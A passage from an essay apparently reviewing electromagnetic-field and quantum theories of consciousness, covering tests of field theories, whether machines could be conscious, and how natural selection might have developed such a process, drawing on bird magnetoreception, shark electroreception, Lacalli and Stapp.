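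A field theorist has to say that the scanner's contribution to the field doesn't count. McFadden can say this because he counts only the part of the field that influences neurons' firing. But then how neurons respond helps determine which part of the field is conscious, so it is less clear that the field alone is the seat of experience. Pockett can't use this answer, since her conscious field doesn't influence behaviour. She could say that only patterns with the right shape count, and that adding a uniform field doesn't change the shape.

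Other outside fields do change experience. *Oscillatory Transcranial Electrical Stimulation and the Amplitude‐Modulated Frequency Dictate the Quantitative Features*, for example, describes people who saw flashes of light when weak currents passed through their heads. Hunt and Jones, in *Fields or firings?* (2023), argue that such changes show the brain's own field has an effect, because changing it would make no difference if it were like Huxley's steam whistle.

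The argument is weaker than it seems, because someone who thinks experience depends only on neurons would expect the same results. Transcranial magnetic stimulation uses a coil beside the head to create a brief electric field in the brain. At about 100 volts per metre, this field is much stronger than the brain's own and directly makes neurons fire. The flashes of light may come from current that spreads to the eyes and stimulates the retina.

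### Where does a conscious field end?

Electric and magnetic fields weaken with distance but have no edges, and physicists describe the whole universe as having a single electromagnetic field. If being one field unifies a person's experience, it is hard to see why two people in the same room don't share a single experience. It is also hard to see why a toaster's field has no experience.

McFadden answers that being made of fields doesn't make something conscious, just as being made of matter doesn't make something alive. He says a conscious field must be complex enough to encode thoughts and must be able to communicate them, which a toaster's field can't do. This fits his account of how people report their experiences. But the field's pattern at a given moment could be the same whether or not it later influenced the speech muscles, so he needs to explain why that influence should decide whether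 the pattern is felt.

Fields weaken rapidly with distance, which keeps people's minds apart but also makes it harder for a field to unify a whole brain. Some patients with severe epilepsy have had an operation that cuts the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. McFadden says the field isn't strong enough to connect the halves by itself. Normally, relays of neurons firing in step carry a pattern between them, so after the operation each half has its own conscious information. But if distant parts of the brain need relays of neurons to share an experience, then neurons do much of the unifying.

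Poom gives nearly the opposite account. He cites evidence that these patients still behave as one conscious agent, and suggests that slow rhythms in the field cross the cut while faster ones can't. Field theorists have therefore used the field to explain both why the patients have two minds and why they have one, so results from such patients can't count for or against the general idea until someone calculates how strong the field is across the cut.

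Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *Don’t forget the boundary problem!*, offer a way to give fields real edges. They want to explain why experience has a sharp limit, why that limit encloses roughly one person rather than a cell or a crowd, why other people can't get inside it, and why it seems to last. Their proposal depends on the field's topology, meaning the features of its shape that survive stretching and bending. It goes roughly like this:

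1. Some lines of an electromagnetic field form closed loops. Physicists have even produced beams of light with knots in them.
2. Activity in the brain might create closed pockets in its field, each lasting perhaps a few milliseconds.
3. While a pocket lasts, it can't exchange information with its surroundings at the relevant wavelengths.
4. Each pocket is a separate subject of experience.
5. One series of pockets also includes activity from the brain's short-term memory, so its members seem to belong to one continuing person.

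Gómez-Emilsson and Percy accept that a brain may contain billions of other pockets, each with a brief and very simple experience. They don't regard this as absurd, since a body also contains trillions of cells that nobody notices. Another advantage of a topological boundary is that observers moving at different speeds would agree about it, whereas they can disagree about whether two distant neurons fired at the same time.

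However, the brain's field doesn't seem suited to making such pockets. Its electric field comes almost entirely from charges and slow currents, and the lines of such a field always run from higher to lower voltage, so they can't form loops. Magnetic field lines do form loops, but the brain's magnetic field is far too weak to affect an ion channel, and its loops extend outside the skull. Closed surfaces of equal voltage also exist, but they nest like contour lines on a map of a hill, and nothing singles out one as the edge of a mind.

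A closed loop wouldn't keep outside influences out anyway, because weak fields pass through one another and add up in tissue, as they do in empty space. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy present their idea as a concept that still needs detailed mathematics. They suggest that scientists first map the brain's field, then look for closed structures in it, and finally use targeted pulses to break them up. If the theory is right, breaking the main pocket should briefly end the person's experience, not just change what they are aware of. They don't predict the pocket's size, which could be anything from micrometres to decimetres.

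Other field theorists put the boundary elsewhere. Mostyn Jones locates consciousness in the strong fields close to ion channels, while Lawrence Ward and Ramón Guevara locate it in a field generated by the thalamus, deep in the brain. Joachim Keppler appeals to the zero-point field, the faint electromagnetic activity that quantum theory says is present even in empty space. The ephaptic experiments don't support any of these theories over the others.

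### Telling the field from the firing

The experiments with slices show that fields affect firing. Saying that the field is experience goes a step further. McFadden calls this step small and has proposed ways to test it. One test uses the drawing that looks like either a vase or two faces. Experimenters would use light to control neurons in a person's visual system and change only the relative timing of their spikes. Each neuron would fire as often as before, but the fields would add up with one timing and cancel with the other. If the person switched between seeing the vase and the faces, McFadden would count this as evidence that the field is experience.

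It would be weak evidence. Timing also affects what signals do at synapses, so a theory based on neurons could explain the switch equally well.

McFadden also suggests applying a field that matches the brain's own but has the opposite phase, so that the two cancel. If people then had less conscious control over their actions, this would be good evidence that the brain's field has an important influence on behaviour. Poom describes a proposal to disrupt the field in the part of the cortex that represents, say, the hand. If the field is conscious, the person should lose feeling in the hand even though the neurons keep working largely as before.

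It is hard to find out what the person feels. To say "I can't feel my hand", they have to move their mouth, which requires some neurons to fire differently. If the disruption changed no firing, the person would say what they would have said without it, whatever had happened to their experience. If it did change some firing, a critic could attribute the lost feeling to that change.

Poom illustrates the difference between the theories with a thought experiment in which engineers spread the brain's neurons through a volume the size of the Earth, about 10 cubic kilometres for each, and connect them with optical fibres fast enough to preserve the timing of their signals. He thinks this network would have no unified experience, because it would have no unified field. Yet if the engineers also gave each neuron the small electrical pushes it used to receive from its neighbours' fields, the network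 would control speech exactly as the original brain did. It would say that its experience was unified and give the same reasons as before.

Experiments could still favour one theory by comparing predictions over many cases. Researchers could look for different patterns of firing that produce the same field, and for similar patterns that produce different fields. If people's reports consistently followed the field, even where the known effects of synapses predicted something else, field theories would have evidence they now lack. Poom acknowledges that changing the field without changing the neurons may be difficult, and nobody has yet made such a comparison.

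## What an organism would gain, and whether a computer could do without it

The brain's electric field slightly influences neurons whether or not this helps the animal. Natural selection can favour this influence, or one from quantum collapse or an unknown force, only if it helps the animal do something that ordinary nerve signals can't do as efficiently. Supporters have proposed three main gains: insight that no computer could have, faster or more efficient calculation with waves, and the binding of separate features into one scene.

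### Insight beyond computation

To show that mathematical understanding isn't computable, Penrose needs a task that people can do reliably and programs can't. One candidate is Turing's problem of telling whether any given program will ever stop, but nobody has shown that people can solve it in every case either. For example, a short program could check each even number above two and stop if it found one that wasn't the sum of two primes. Mathematicians worked for more than 250 years without settling whether that program would stop.

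A finite test couldn't prove that people do something non-computable, because a computer could store all the answers in a table and look them up. An animal meets only a finite number of situations in its life, so selection can't favor non-computability itself, only getting answers faster or with fewer resources. That advantage could still be large. A table answering every possible 100-bit question would have about 10³⁰ entries, and a brain with a non-computable process might need far less machinery. But nobody can calculate the saving without an equation for the process.

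### Computing with waves

One popular argument for field theories starts with a lens. It concerns the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of striped patterns of different widths and directions. For an image f, the strength of each pattern is

F(u, v) = ∬ f(x, y) · e^(−2πi(ux + vy)) dx dy

where u and v specify the width and direction of the stripes. Every value of F depends on every point in the image. A computer needs about n log n steps to calculate the transform of an image with n pixels. But if laser light shines through a transparency of the image and then through a lens, the transform appears as a pattern of light behind the lens. Supporters put the times at a couple of seconds for a personal computer and 0.3 nanoseconds for the lens, and suggest that the brain's field might be just as efficient.

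Both figures are about right. Light travels 9 centimetres in 0.3 nanoseconds, a reasonable distance for such a device. Meech, Tsoutsouras and Stanley-Marbell (2023), in *The Data Conversion Bottleneck in Analog Computing Accelerators*, found that an ordinary processor took 0.9 seconds to transform an image of 5,000 by 5,000 pixels. But the comparison is unfair, because the lens's time excludes loading the image and reading the result.

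Meech and colleagues built an optical device that took 5.2 seconds to compute the Fourier transform of a 1,024 by 768 pixel image, including the time spent moving data. Software on the small computer that controlled the device took 0.22 seconds. The device spent 99.6% of its time moving data, partly because its components were designed for updating displays. Faster components would help, but even if moving data took no time, a program that did almost nothing but Fourier transforms would run only about 45 times faster.

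Supporters also point out that the lens takes the same time however many pixels there are. But something still has to load and read each pixel, so the time for the whole job grows at least in proportion to n. The lens saves only the factor of log n, which is about 25 for an image of 25 million pixels.

Waves can save much more on other tasks. Multiplying a list of N numbers by an N-by-N table takes N² multiplications but only N inputs. *The physics of optical computing* (McMahon, 2023) describes how light passing through white paint does this with a random table more than a million numbers wide. According to McMahon, the potential advantage of optical computers comes from features such as light's huge range of frequencies, the number of beams that can work in parallel and how little energy they lose, rather than from the speed of light.

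A brain wouldn't have to convert digital data into a field and back, because its neurons produce the field and respond to it directly. But the field can't calculate the way light in a lens does. A lens 5 centimetres wide is about 100,000 wavelengths across, so light from different points arrives at different stages of its cycle, and the calculation depends on those differences. *Quasistatic approximation in neuromodulation* (Wang, Peterchev and colleagues, 2024) puts the wavelength in neural tissue at around 10 metres even at 100,000 cycles a second. The wavelength is longer still at the brain's much slower rhythms, so the field lacks these differences. Its voltage at any point is just a weighted sum of the currents.

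Synapses also calculate weighted sums, and learning changes their weights. The field's weights depend on distances and on how well the tissue conducts, so a brain can't easily adjust them.

Ignoring wave effects gives an equation for the brain's electric field that has no explicit time term, but the field still changes over time because the currents do. The approximation only assumes that the field responds to the currents with negligible delay. *Imaging of brain electric field networks with spatially resolved EEG* objects to the missing time term and argues that ignoring wave effects has caused confusion about the brain's electrical activity.

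Waves of neural activity travel more slowly than light, so they have short wavelengths even at low frequencies. In the cut slices of hippocampus, they travelled at about 0.1 metres a second, which gives a wavelength of 1 centimetre at 10 cycles a second. Such waves could interfere within a brain, but they would take 0.9 seconds to cover the 9 centimetres that light covers in 0.3 nanoseconds. The ordinary processor also needed 0.9 seconds for its 25-million-pixel transform.

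Fields might still save energy. In *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, McFadden (2025) compares the brain's 20 watts with the 28 million watts used by the supercomputer Fugaku. He suggests that field computation explains part of the difference, because a field needs no wiring and can influence neurons without making them fire, and firing uses a lot of energy. But brains and supercomputers differ in many other ways, so a better test would measure how much energy the same neural circuit needs for a task with and without its field.

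### A small gain in the fly's nose

The best example of a useful field effect comes from fruit flies, whose smell neurons sit in small groups inside hairs on the antennae. Zhang, Tsang and colleagues ran a single metal electrode through two hairs at a time and showed that the neurons inhibit each other electrically, without synapses (*Asymmetric ephaptic inhibition between compartmentalized olfactory receptor neurons*, 2019).

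Pannunzi and Nowotny (2021), in *Non-synaptic interactions between olfactory receptor neurons*, used a computer model to examine what flies might gain from this. They tested how well the model identified the proportions of two odours in a mixture and distinguished one source from two. Odours from one source tend to arrive together, so both neurons respond at once and inhibit each other. The inhibition has little effect when the odours come from separate sources, because they arrive at different moments.

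Pannunzi and Nowotny compared versions of the model with electrical inhibition, with synaptic inhibition at the next stage of processing, with both and with neither. Electrical inhibition did better than synaptic inhibition on both tasks, and the combination did best. But electrical inhibition also narrowed the range of concentrations that neurons sharing a hair could respond to, especially if both neurons were sensitive to the same odour.

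An experiment on real flies partly supported this. *Olfactory receptor neurons are sensitive to stimulus onset asynchrony* reports that the inhibition depended on how closely the two odours were correlated in time, but only in the smaller neuron of the pair. The smaller neuron's effect on the larger one may be too weak for the experiment to detect.

A field effect can therefore do a specific job better than synapses, at least in a model, though this particular effect works only inside a single hair.

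### Binding features into one scene

Suppose an animal has to recognise 100 shapes in 10 colours, moving in 8 directions, at 100 places. It would need 800,000 neurons if each combination had its own neuron, but only 218 if each feature did. With only feature neurons, however, a red square beside a blue circle would activate the same colour and shape neurons as a blue square beside a red circle, so the brain also needs a way to track which features belong together. Pearce suggests that solving this problem was perhaps the greatest achievement of animal brains.

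An ordinary computer can track which features belong to which object by keeping a record for each one, with entries for its colour, shape, direction and place. Pearce thinks this involves no unified experience. When someone plays a video game, he says, the screen shows only separate pixels, and the player's mind binds them into characters. Even if he is right about experience, that doesn't show that unity improves performance. Showing that would require finding something an animal with unified experience could do that a machine with good records couldn't.

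Researchers could look for such an advantage by showing people several coloured shapes very briefly and asking which colour went with which shape. In the 1980s the psychologist Anne Treisman found that people sometimes get this wrong, combining the colour of one letter with the shape of another. Anyone who proposes that a field or a quantum state binds features together automatically would have to explain these mistakes.

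McFadden suggests harder tasks that he thinks require a conscious grasp of the whole, such as seeing what is wrong with a drawing of an impossible triangle, freeing a rope from the spokes of a bicycle wheel, and understanding a line by the war poet Wilfred Owen that compares red lips with bloodstained stones. None of these tasks isolates the effect of a field. A computer may have met the triangle many times in its training data, so a fair test would need new impossible figures. Language models can explain Owen's line, though McFadden could say they learned how from literary critics. A robot might fail to free the rope because its hands are clumsy. If a digital machine succeeds at one of these tasks, the task doesn't need a field, but if it fails, it could have failed for many reasons other than lacking one.

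In McFadden's theory, a unified field also has a drawback. He argues that because there is only one field, people can consciously do only one thing at a time. Someone can whistle while riding a bicycle, but can't chat while doing long division in their head.

### The simulation argument

Suppose that X, the proposed process, does give brains an advantage. There is still an argument that nothing needs X in order to talk about experience:

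1. X affects neurons according to laws that a computer can calculate as accurately as necessary.
2. A computer simulates a whole brain, including X and its effects on the neurons.
3. The simulated neurons fire as real ones would or, if chance is involved, in one of the ways real ones might.
4. So the simulated person describes the taste of coffee, says "I am conscious" and wonders why.
5. The computer calculates X but doesn't contain it.
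6. So a system can say all these things without containing X.

A one-line program can print "I am conscious", so the argument is only about reports that arise in the same way as a person's. Anyone who thinks such reports require X itself has to reject the first step and hold that no computer can simulate X.

The argument shows only that something else with the same effects could take X's place. X may still do something in a real brain. Removing it might leave a person unable to describe their experience, just as removing the electric fields across membranes would stop neurons from firing.

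### A simulated field is not a field

A field theorist can accept the whole argument and still say that experience requires a real field, so the computer simulates an experience without having one, just as it can simulate a storm without making anyone wet.

On this view, a person's words can still depend on their experience. Similarly, an altimeter in an aircraft and one in a flight simulator may both read 3,000 metres, but only the aircraft's reading depends on its actual altitude. However, someone who could see only the altimeter wouldn't know whether they were flying. A field theorist needs something like Chalmers's idea of acquaintance to explain how people know they are not like the simulated person, and so can't use people's reports as evidence for a real field.

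A simulated calculator really adds numbers, but a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. Functionalists think experience is like addition, and field theorists think it is like wetness. The simulation argument clarifies this disagreement but can't settle it.

A panpsychist might add that the computer's chips also have fields, which may involve some experience. But the same program could produce the same words on very different chips, so there is no reason to expect the experience to match the words.

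### Speed and energy

A process can be useful to an animal even if a computer could simulate it, because the simulation may be too slow. A simulation that took a year to work out the next second would not help an animal escape from a tiger.

Simulating the processes proposed by quantum theories of consciousness could take enormous computing resources. Describing 300 particles with two states each takes about 10⁹⁰ numbers in the general case, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. An ordinary computer could never store them all, although a quantum computer might be able to simulate the particles directly.

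The brain's electric field is much easier to simulate. Wang and colleagues explain that, under the usual approximation, the field from each source keeps the same pattern in space and only its strength changes. A computer can therefore calculate each pattern once and add the patterns together as the currents change. If each of 10¹¹ neurons responds to the fields of 200 neighbours, and the computer updates them 1,000 times a second, it needs

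10¹¹ × 200 × 1,000 = 2 × 10¹⁶ multiplications per second

McMahon reports that one Nvidia H100 chip can do 4 × 10¹⁵ simple multiplications a second using less than 1,000 watts. Five chips working at full capacity would be enough for the simple version of the simulation, and they could use up to 5,000 watts, 250 times as much as the whole brain. A realistic simulation would need many more chips, because each neuron has many patches of membrane and large groups of distant neurons also contribute to the field.

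Natural selection would therefore tend to favor a real field over a simulated one if the brain needed a field. This helps to answer the selection question, but it doesn't refute the simulation argument, because a slow, resource-intensive simulation would still output the claim that it was conscious.

### Penrose's reply

Penrose rejects the first step. If collapse follows a law that no program can reproduce, a simulated brain will eventually behave differently from a real one. His view avoids the conclusion and predicts that no digital computer will ever fully match human understanding.

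The non-computable law that Penrose seeks would have to affect what people say about their experience, not just their mathematical reasoning. Otherwise a computer could reproduce those reports without it. Until he formulates such a law, his theory offers only random outcomes, which a computer could imitate.

### Which machines could be conscious?

On most of these theories, whether a machine is conscious depends on its hardware and not on its program.

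| Theory | An ordinary digital computer | A machine that might be conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered force | Not conscious unless its parts happen to interact with the force in the right way | One built to interact with the force as brains do |
| Penrose and Hameroff | At most, scattered moments of proto-consciousness | One with a large, organised superposition that collapses by itself |
| Chalmers and McQueen, using integrated information theory | Depends on how its circuits affect one another | One with the right kind of feedback |
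| Pearce | No unified experience | One whose parts share a single quantum state |
| Pockett | Not conscious unless its field has the right shape | Any device that produces that shape |
| McFadden | Never conscious | One whose field carries complex information and influences what it does |

Under Penrose and Hameroff's theory, a quantum computer wouldn't automatically be conscious, because its superpositions displace very little mass. McFadden leaves open whether a quantum computer has experiences, since some quantum states physically combine information, as fields do.

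In 2023 McFadden distinguished consciousness from intelligence, and said that neurons, electronic circuits or even insect colonies could produce intelligence. In his view, conventional computers can be intelligent but never conscious, because engineers design them so that stray fields don't affect their output. He said that if a conventional computer were shown to be conscious, this would refute any theory in which the conscious field influences behaviour. But it is hard to see what would show this, because even if a digital computer said everything a conscious person says, he could attribute that to intelligence alone.

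In 2025 McFadden made the stronger claim that general intelligence comes from consciousness, so conventional computers can't have it. This claim is easier to test than his earlier position, but hard to reconcile with it. It also conflicts with the physics of his own theory. He says the brain's field is an ordinary classical one, and a digital computer can solve the equations for such a field. The field could therefore make a brain faster or more efficient, but couldn't give it an ability that digital computers lack in principle. Recent AI proofs in mathematics are also evidence against his claim. McFadden could reply that mathematics doesn't require general intelligence, but he would then have to say which tasks do.

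He proposes a hybrid computer in which ordinary logic circuits generate electromagnetic fields that interfere with one another, and sensitive components let the result change what the circuits do. He calls the design very sketchy and says it is unclear how such a machine would learn. If it outperformed a conventional computer that used the same energy, that would be good evidence that computing with fields is useful, but not that the machine felt anything.

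## How natural selection could have found and refined the process

A process can be useful to animals and still never become part of how their brains work. Natural selection can't work towards a future benefit. It only spreads inherited differences that already help the animals that have them. For selection to have built a link between neurons and X, the proposed process behind consciousness, three things must be true:

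1. X already affected some animals' nerve cells by accident, before anything had adapted to it.
2. Animals differed in how X affected them, and their offspring inherited the differences.
3. Small improvements in the link helped animals leave more offspring.

The eye meets all three conditions. Many cells contain molecules that react to light. Even a flat patch of such cells lets an animal tell day from night, and each slight deepening of the patch into a cup makes it easier to tell where the light is coming from. In 1994 Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated that selection could turn a flat patch into an eye with a lens in fewer than 400,000 generations, through steps that each changed some part by 1%.

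Selection can act on very small improvements. If a mutation gives its carriers a fraction s more offspring on average, its chance of spreading through the whole population is about 2s, so an advantage of 0.1% gives it a 0.2% chance. In a population of N = 10,000, a mutation with no effect has a 1/(2N), or 0.005%, chance of spreading by luck. Luck matters more than selection only when the advantage is below about 1/(2N), which here is one part in 20,000.

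This helps supporters of X, because X only has to benefit animals on average, even if it makes no obvious difference to any one of them.

### The magnetic compass of birds

Migrating birds seem to use the Earth's magnetic field, an influence far weaker than thermal noise. In the 1960s Wolfgang Wiltschko showed that caged European robins hop in the direction they would normally migrate, and change direction when experimenters rotate the magnetic field around the cage.

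The Earth's magnetic field changes the energy of an electron's spin by about 6 billionths of an electronvolt, which is nearly five million times smaller than typical thermal energy. By the formula used earlier for ion channels, a sensor in thermal equilibrium would need about 9 × 10¹³ independent readings to raise this signal to one standard deviation above chance.

The leading explanation for how birds sense the Earth's magnetic field is that light creates radical pairs in cryptochrome, a protein in their eyes, and the field changes what the pairs turn into. A photon of blue light supplies almost 500 million times as much energy as the field, so the field only has to influence a reaction the light has already started.

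Several experiments support this explanation. In 2004 Thorsten Ritz and colleagues disoriented robins with radio-frequency fields hundreds of times weaker than the Earth's, which should disturb electron spins but not a compass made of magnetic grains. In 2014 Svenja Engels and colleagues reported that robins on a university campus in Germany could use their compass only when aluminium screens blocked the city's electrical noise. In 2021 Jingjing Xu and colleagues showed that magnetic fields affect a robin cryptochrome in a test tube more than they affect the versions from chickens and pigeons, which don't migrate.

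The mechanism is still in dispute. Xu's team used fields much stronger than the Earth's, and nobody has shown that robins need this cryptochrome to find their way. Theorists also struggle to explain why such weak radio-frequency fields would disrupt a radical pair. Some of the evidence for cryptochrome came from experiments in which fruit flies seemed to respond to magnetic fields, but in 2023 a team that tested nearly 100,000 flies in a maze failed to reproduce those results. In 2025 David Keays and colleagues found that magnetic fields activate part of the pigeon brain even in the dark. They think the fields create small electric currents in the pigeon's inner ear, which would not require radical pairs.

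Whatever the mechanism, the behaviour shows that we can't dismiss an influence on a living thing only because its energy is far below thermal energy. A critic also has to show that no chemical reaction already under way could respond to the influence.

If cryptochrome is the sensor, its history fits the three conditions well. Plants and animals use cryptochromes for other purposes, such as setting their daily rhythms, so birds would have had radical pairs before they had a compass. Corinna Langebrake and colleagues reported in 2023 that the gene for the robin's cryptochrome shows signs of selection in songbirds, while parrots and hummingbirds have lost it.

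But sensing the Earth's magnetic field is easier than using X. The field is steady, so a bird can average the signal over many cells and several seconds. X has to carry new information about a taste or a sound within a fraction of a second, and neurons have to be able to change X as well as respond to it.

### The electric sense of fish

Sharks and rays can detect electric fields of about half a microvolt per metre, roughly two million times weaker than the fields between neurons in a human brain. In 1971 Adrianus Kalmijn showed that they use this sense to hunt. Sharks found a flatfish under the sand even when a chamber of jelly blocked its smell but let its electric field through. They could not find it when he added a thin plastic film that blocked the field, and they attacked buried electrodes that imitated the fish's field.

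Sharks' electric sense organs are canals filled with conducting jelly, each leading from a pore in the skin to a cluster of receptor cells. Along a canal 10 centimetres long, a field of half a microvolt per metre produces 0.05 microvolts, about an eightieth of the thermal noise in a cortical neuron's voltage. If the receptor cells are as noisy as cortical neurons, averaging over about 7,000 of them would reduce the noise to the size of the signal. A shark has hundreds of canals, each with many receptor cells, so averaging over that many is feasible.

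Selection seems to have produced these receptors by adjusting ordinary parts. In 2017 Nicholas Bellono, Duncan Leitch and David Julius found that the receptor cells of a skate, a relative of sharks, use a calcium channel that opens at an unusually low voltage because of a few charged amino acids. Pigeons have a similar version of the channel in the inner ear, which is one reason Keays and colleagues think the birds sense magnetic fields there.

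The ancestors of most modern bony fish lost their electric sense, but catfish and some other groups later evolved a new one, and so did the platypus. Nerve cells already respond to voltage, so selection had a starting point each time.

This is encouraging for field theories of consciousness, but less so for theories based on an undiscovered force. Animals that detect very weak electric fields have specialised organs that anatomists can dissect, and nobody has found anything in the brain that looks like an organ for detecting an unknown force.

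### Tuning neurons to the brain's own field

According to McFadden, selection could have started because some neurons in any busy brain are close to their firing threshold, so the electric field from their neighbours will sometimes affect whether they fire. Where this improved an animal's performance, selection would have made neurons more sensitive to these fields by keeping them near threshold, reducing the insulation around their fibres, or lining them up so that their fields add together.

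Elsewhere in the brain, the field would have interfered with reflexes and well-practised movements, which need to be reliable, so selection would have made the neurons behind them less sensitive to it. McFadden concludes that brains would inevitably divide into a conscious system that uses the field and an unconscious one that does not. As an everyday sign of this interference, he notes that people easily stumble when playing a familiar piece of music if they try to control each movement.

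He also suggests that the conscious system gained a way to guide learning. When someone learns to ride a bicycle, the field pushes neurons towards or away from firing until the movements come out right. Neurons that repeatedly fire together strengthen their synapses, so after enough practice the movements no longer need the field. This gives a physical mechanism for James's idea that consciousness loads the dice, although ordinary signals between neurons could guide learning in the same way.

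Experiments on brain slices show that fields affect firing, so the starting point is secure. The division into two systems is much less certain. McFadden's main example of a system unaffected by the field is the cerebellum, whose folds make neighbouring fields cancel. But folding also packs a large sheet of neurons into a small space, and the cerebellum contains one of the clearest cases of neurons influencing each other electrically without synapses. Insulation isn't clear evidence either, since its main benefit is faster signals.

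Poom adds evidence that genes can alter the effect. In fruit flies, the electrical interaction that lets sweetness suppress bitterness involves an ion channel called HCN, and a human version of the channel can replace the fly's. Mutations in such a channel could make the interaction stronger or weaker. He also points out that two brains with the same wiring but differently arranged cells would produce different fields. Selection could therefore change the field by changing the brain's shape but not its connections. Crows show signs of consciousness but lack the layered cortex of mammals, so Poom thinks their ancestors may have evolved another arrangement that produces coherent fields.

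Poom cites an experiment from the 1990s in which Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a reprogrammable chip. The algorithm repeatedly copied the best designs with random changes. After a few thousand generations, the circuit could distinguish two tones. Some of its cells had no wired connection to the output, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. Poom infers that these cells influenced the others through electromagnetic fields. Thompson didn't establish the cause, and the cells may also have interacted through the shared power supply.

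The chip shows that selection can exploit a physical side effect that no engineer planned to use. However, the circuit became unreliable when the temperature changed. A brain that depended on weak fields would have to keep working during fever, in cold weather and after minor injuries.

### Lacalli's map of circuits

McFadden and Poom explain how selection could tune a field. The biologist Thurston Lacalli focuses more on what would happen to experience during that tuning.

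Lacalli (2021), in *Consciousness as a Product of Evolution*, starts with what he calls selector circuits, which determine the experience a stimulus produces. He imagines a map on which each point is a possible selector circuit and similar circuits lie close together. Most of the map is sea, where circuits produce no experience. Each island contains all the circuits that produce one kind of experience, such as fear.

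Mutations and accidents of development shift an animal's circuits slightly in every generation. In some circuits, a slight shift can easily eliminate the experience or replace it with a different one, so selection favours circuits that keep producing the same experience despite these changes. Selection also separates experiences that would be dangerous to confuse.

It is practically impossible for all the mutations a complex process needs to arise at once. Suppose it takes ten particular mutations, each of which occurs in one birth in a million. All ten would occur together in one birth in 10⁶⁰. But if each mutation helps by itself, a population with a million births per generation will produce the next one about once a generation, and sooner or later it will spread.

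Lacalli concludes that the function of consciousness is to let brains reach circuits they otherwise could not. This is true only if consciousness is an advantage at every step, and a theory of its evolution has to explain that advantage.

A second map shows the experiences themselves. On it, a pinprick is a single point, musical pitches form a line, and colours form a loop, since violet leads back to red. Lacalli (2022), in *On the origins and evolution of qualia*, treats the range of possible experiences as fixed, like the set of minerals in seawater, one of which, calcium, animals came to use for their shells. Early experiences may have been mixtures that later separated. For example, one general bad feeling could have divided into fear, panic and disgust, and one sensation of vibration into touch and hearing.

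This is a plausible account of how a few experiences became many. But selection does not determine where the islands are or which experience belongs to each. Those are the linking laws that Chalmers and Kent are looking for, and Lacalli takes them as given.

In *Consciousness and its hard problems* (2023), Lacalli considers how the very first experience arose. He says random variation could have produced it only if some circuits were already "on the cusp" of consciousness. They must also have been close to having a link between experience and behaviour, because selection could not favour experience without one. Lacalli thinks experience and this link could have developed together, each supporting the other at every step. He acknowledges that this doesn't explain how brains reached that point.

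### Effects without control

In the same article, Lacalli describes how an experience could affect behaviour without giving the animal any control over it. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that certain electromagnetic fields are experiences:

1. An animal has two nerve pathways from the same sense organ to the same muscles, and both normally produce the same response.
2. In one of them, a cluster of neurons also produces a field that affects a second cluster.
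3. The field happens to speed up or delay the response to a certain smell, and this helps the animal.
4. Over many generations, selection strengthens the pathway with the field and weakens the other.

The field is now a necessary part of the circuit. If the field is an experience, the experience changes what the animal does, but the animal can't use it to decide anything. Natural selection fixed the response over generations, and the animal carries it out like a reflex. Lacalli suggests that some fish or amphibians might still be in this condition.

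The field would also have the same effect on the second cluster whether the experience felt like pain, like the smell of a rose or like nothing.

Lacalli (2024), in *Mental causation*, tries to give the quality of experience a role again, using the example of a newly hatched bird. Some of its movements are too vigorous and cause pain, which makes it keep still for a while. The synapses behind those movements are then less active, and the developing brain removes inactive synapses. The bird becomes gentler without remembering anything. Lacalli thinks selection would favour whichever sensation stopped the bird most effectively, so an injured bird would experience the smell of a rose if that had worked better than pain.

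Lacalli suggests that a strong field with a narrow range of frequencies would be best at suppressing movement, and that a sharp pain may be a field of this kind. This could explain why selection favoured such a field, but not why the field hurts, which is the problem of swapped pain and pleasure again. He admits a related difficulty: if some fields are not conscious, he sees no reason in principle why they couldn't do the same job. He replies that perhaps every sufficiently strong field is conscious, or that conscious fields have some advantage in how neurons respond to them, but he has no evidence for either.

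Lacalli thinks an animal also needs memories of past events so that it can compare its options and choose deliberately. He suggests that consciousness may first have been useful for labelling memories. A bird that has seen a predator in one tree would then avoid that tree and not all trees. But computers label stored records too, so the example doesn't show that the label has to be felt.

### Stapp's requirement

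In *The evolution of consciousness* (1996), Stapp tested theories of physics by asking whether they would allow natural selection to develop consciousness. He argued that consciousness can't affect behaviour in classical physics, so selection could not have developed it to its human form. Quantum theory allows it to affect behaviour, but in his view only some versions of the theory do so in a way that selection could act on. Physicalists reject his starting premise, as they do James's.

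Stapp (1999) points out in *Quantum Ontologies and Mind-Matter Synthesis* that natural selection couldn't have favoured consciousness just because it takes part in individual events. If collapse makes no difference to average behaviour, he writes, the idea that consciousness evolved because it helped survival is "nonsense". Chalmers and McQueen's main model has this problem, because its collapses follow the standard probabilities.

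To show that his own theory does better, Stapp works through a small example. A brain is in an equal superposition of two similar patterns of activity, only one of which leads to a useful action. Half the probability of the useful pattern passes into the action, and then the two patterns mix. The probability of finding the brain in the useful pattern is now

without a question: P = ¾y − y/√2 ≈ 0.04y

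with a question: P = ¾y

where y is the pattern's probability at the start, here one half. The "question" is the mind's act of asking whether the brain is in the useful pattern, and it removes the interference between the two. It raises the probability from about 2% to 37.5%, which leaves more to produce the action at the next step, so the animal acts sooner.

The result depends on how the patterns mix. If the interference term had the opposite sign, the probability would be about 73% without the question, and asking it would halve that probability. Selection could perhaps favour brains in which the sign helps. But decoherence also removes interference, and then the probability is 37.5% whether or not the mind asks anything. Stapp's mechanism can help an animal only if the two patterns are so similar that they affect their surroundings in almost the same way.

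Stapp then compares two species that differ only in that one links useful actions to conscious experiences in this way. Members of that species act faster and are more likely to survive, and over generations their experiences become better suited to their needs. This describes how selection would improve the link once a species had it, but not how the first species acquired it.

In *Why Classical Mechanics Cannot Naturally Accommodate Consciousness But Quantum Mechanics Can*, Stapp suggested that no basic law fixes where in the brain quantum states collapse. The location could therefore vary, and selection could have tied it to large-scale patterns of activity, because these can control what an animal does next. But genes affect behaviour by changing proteins, and Stapp would have to say which change in a protein moves the location of collapse.

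### A fish, a shock and 2,500 trials

In *Quantum Consciousness*, the physicist Richard Mould tries to describe the first animal that used pain. He imagines a fish touching an electric probe. Its nervous system enters a superposition in which the fish either pulls away and feels no pain or keeps touching the probe and feels pain, each with a probability of 50%. Mould proposes that pain lowers the probability of the painful alternative, so the fish pulls away. Fish that felt pain when escaping and comfort when in danger would die out.

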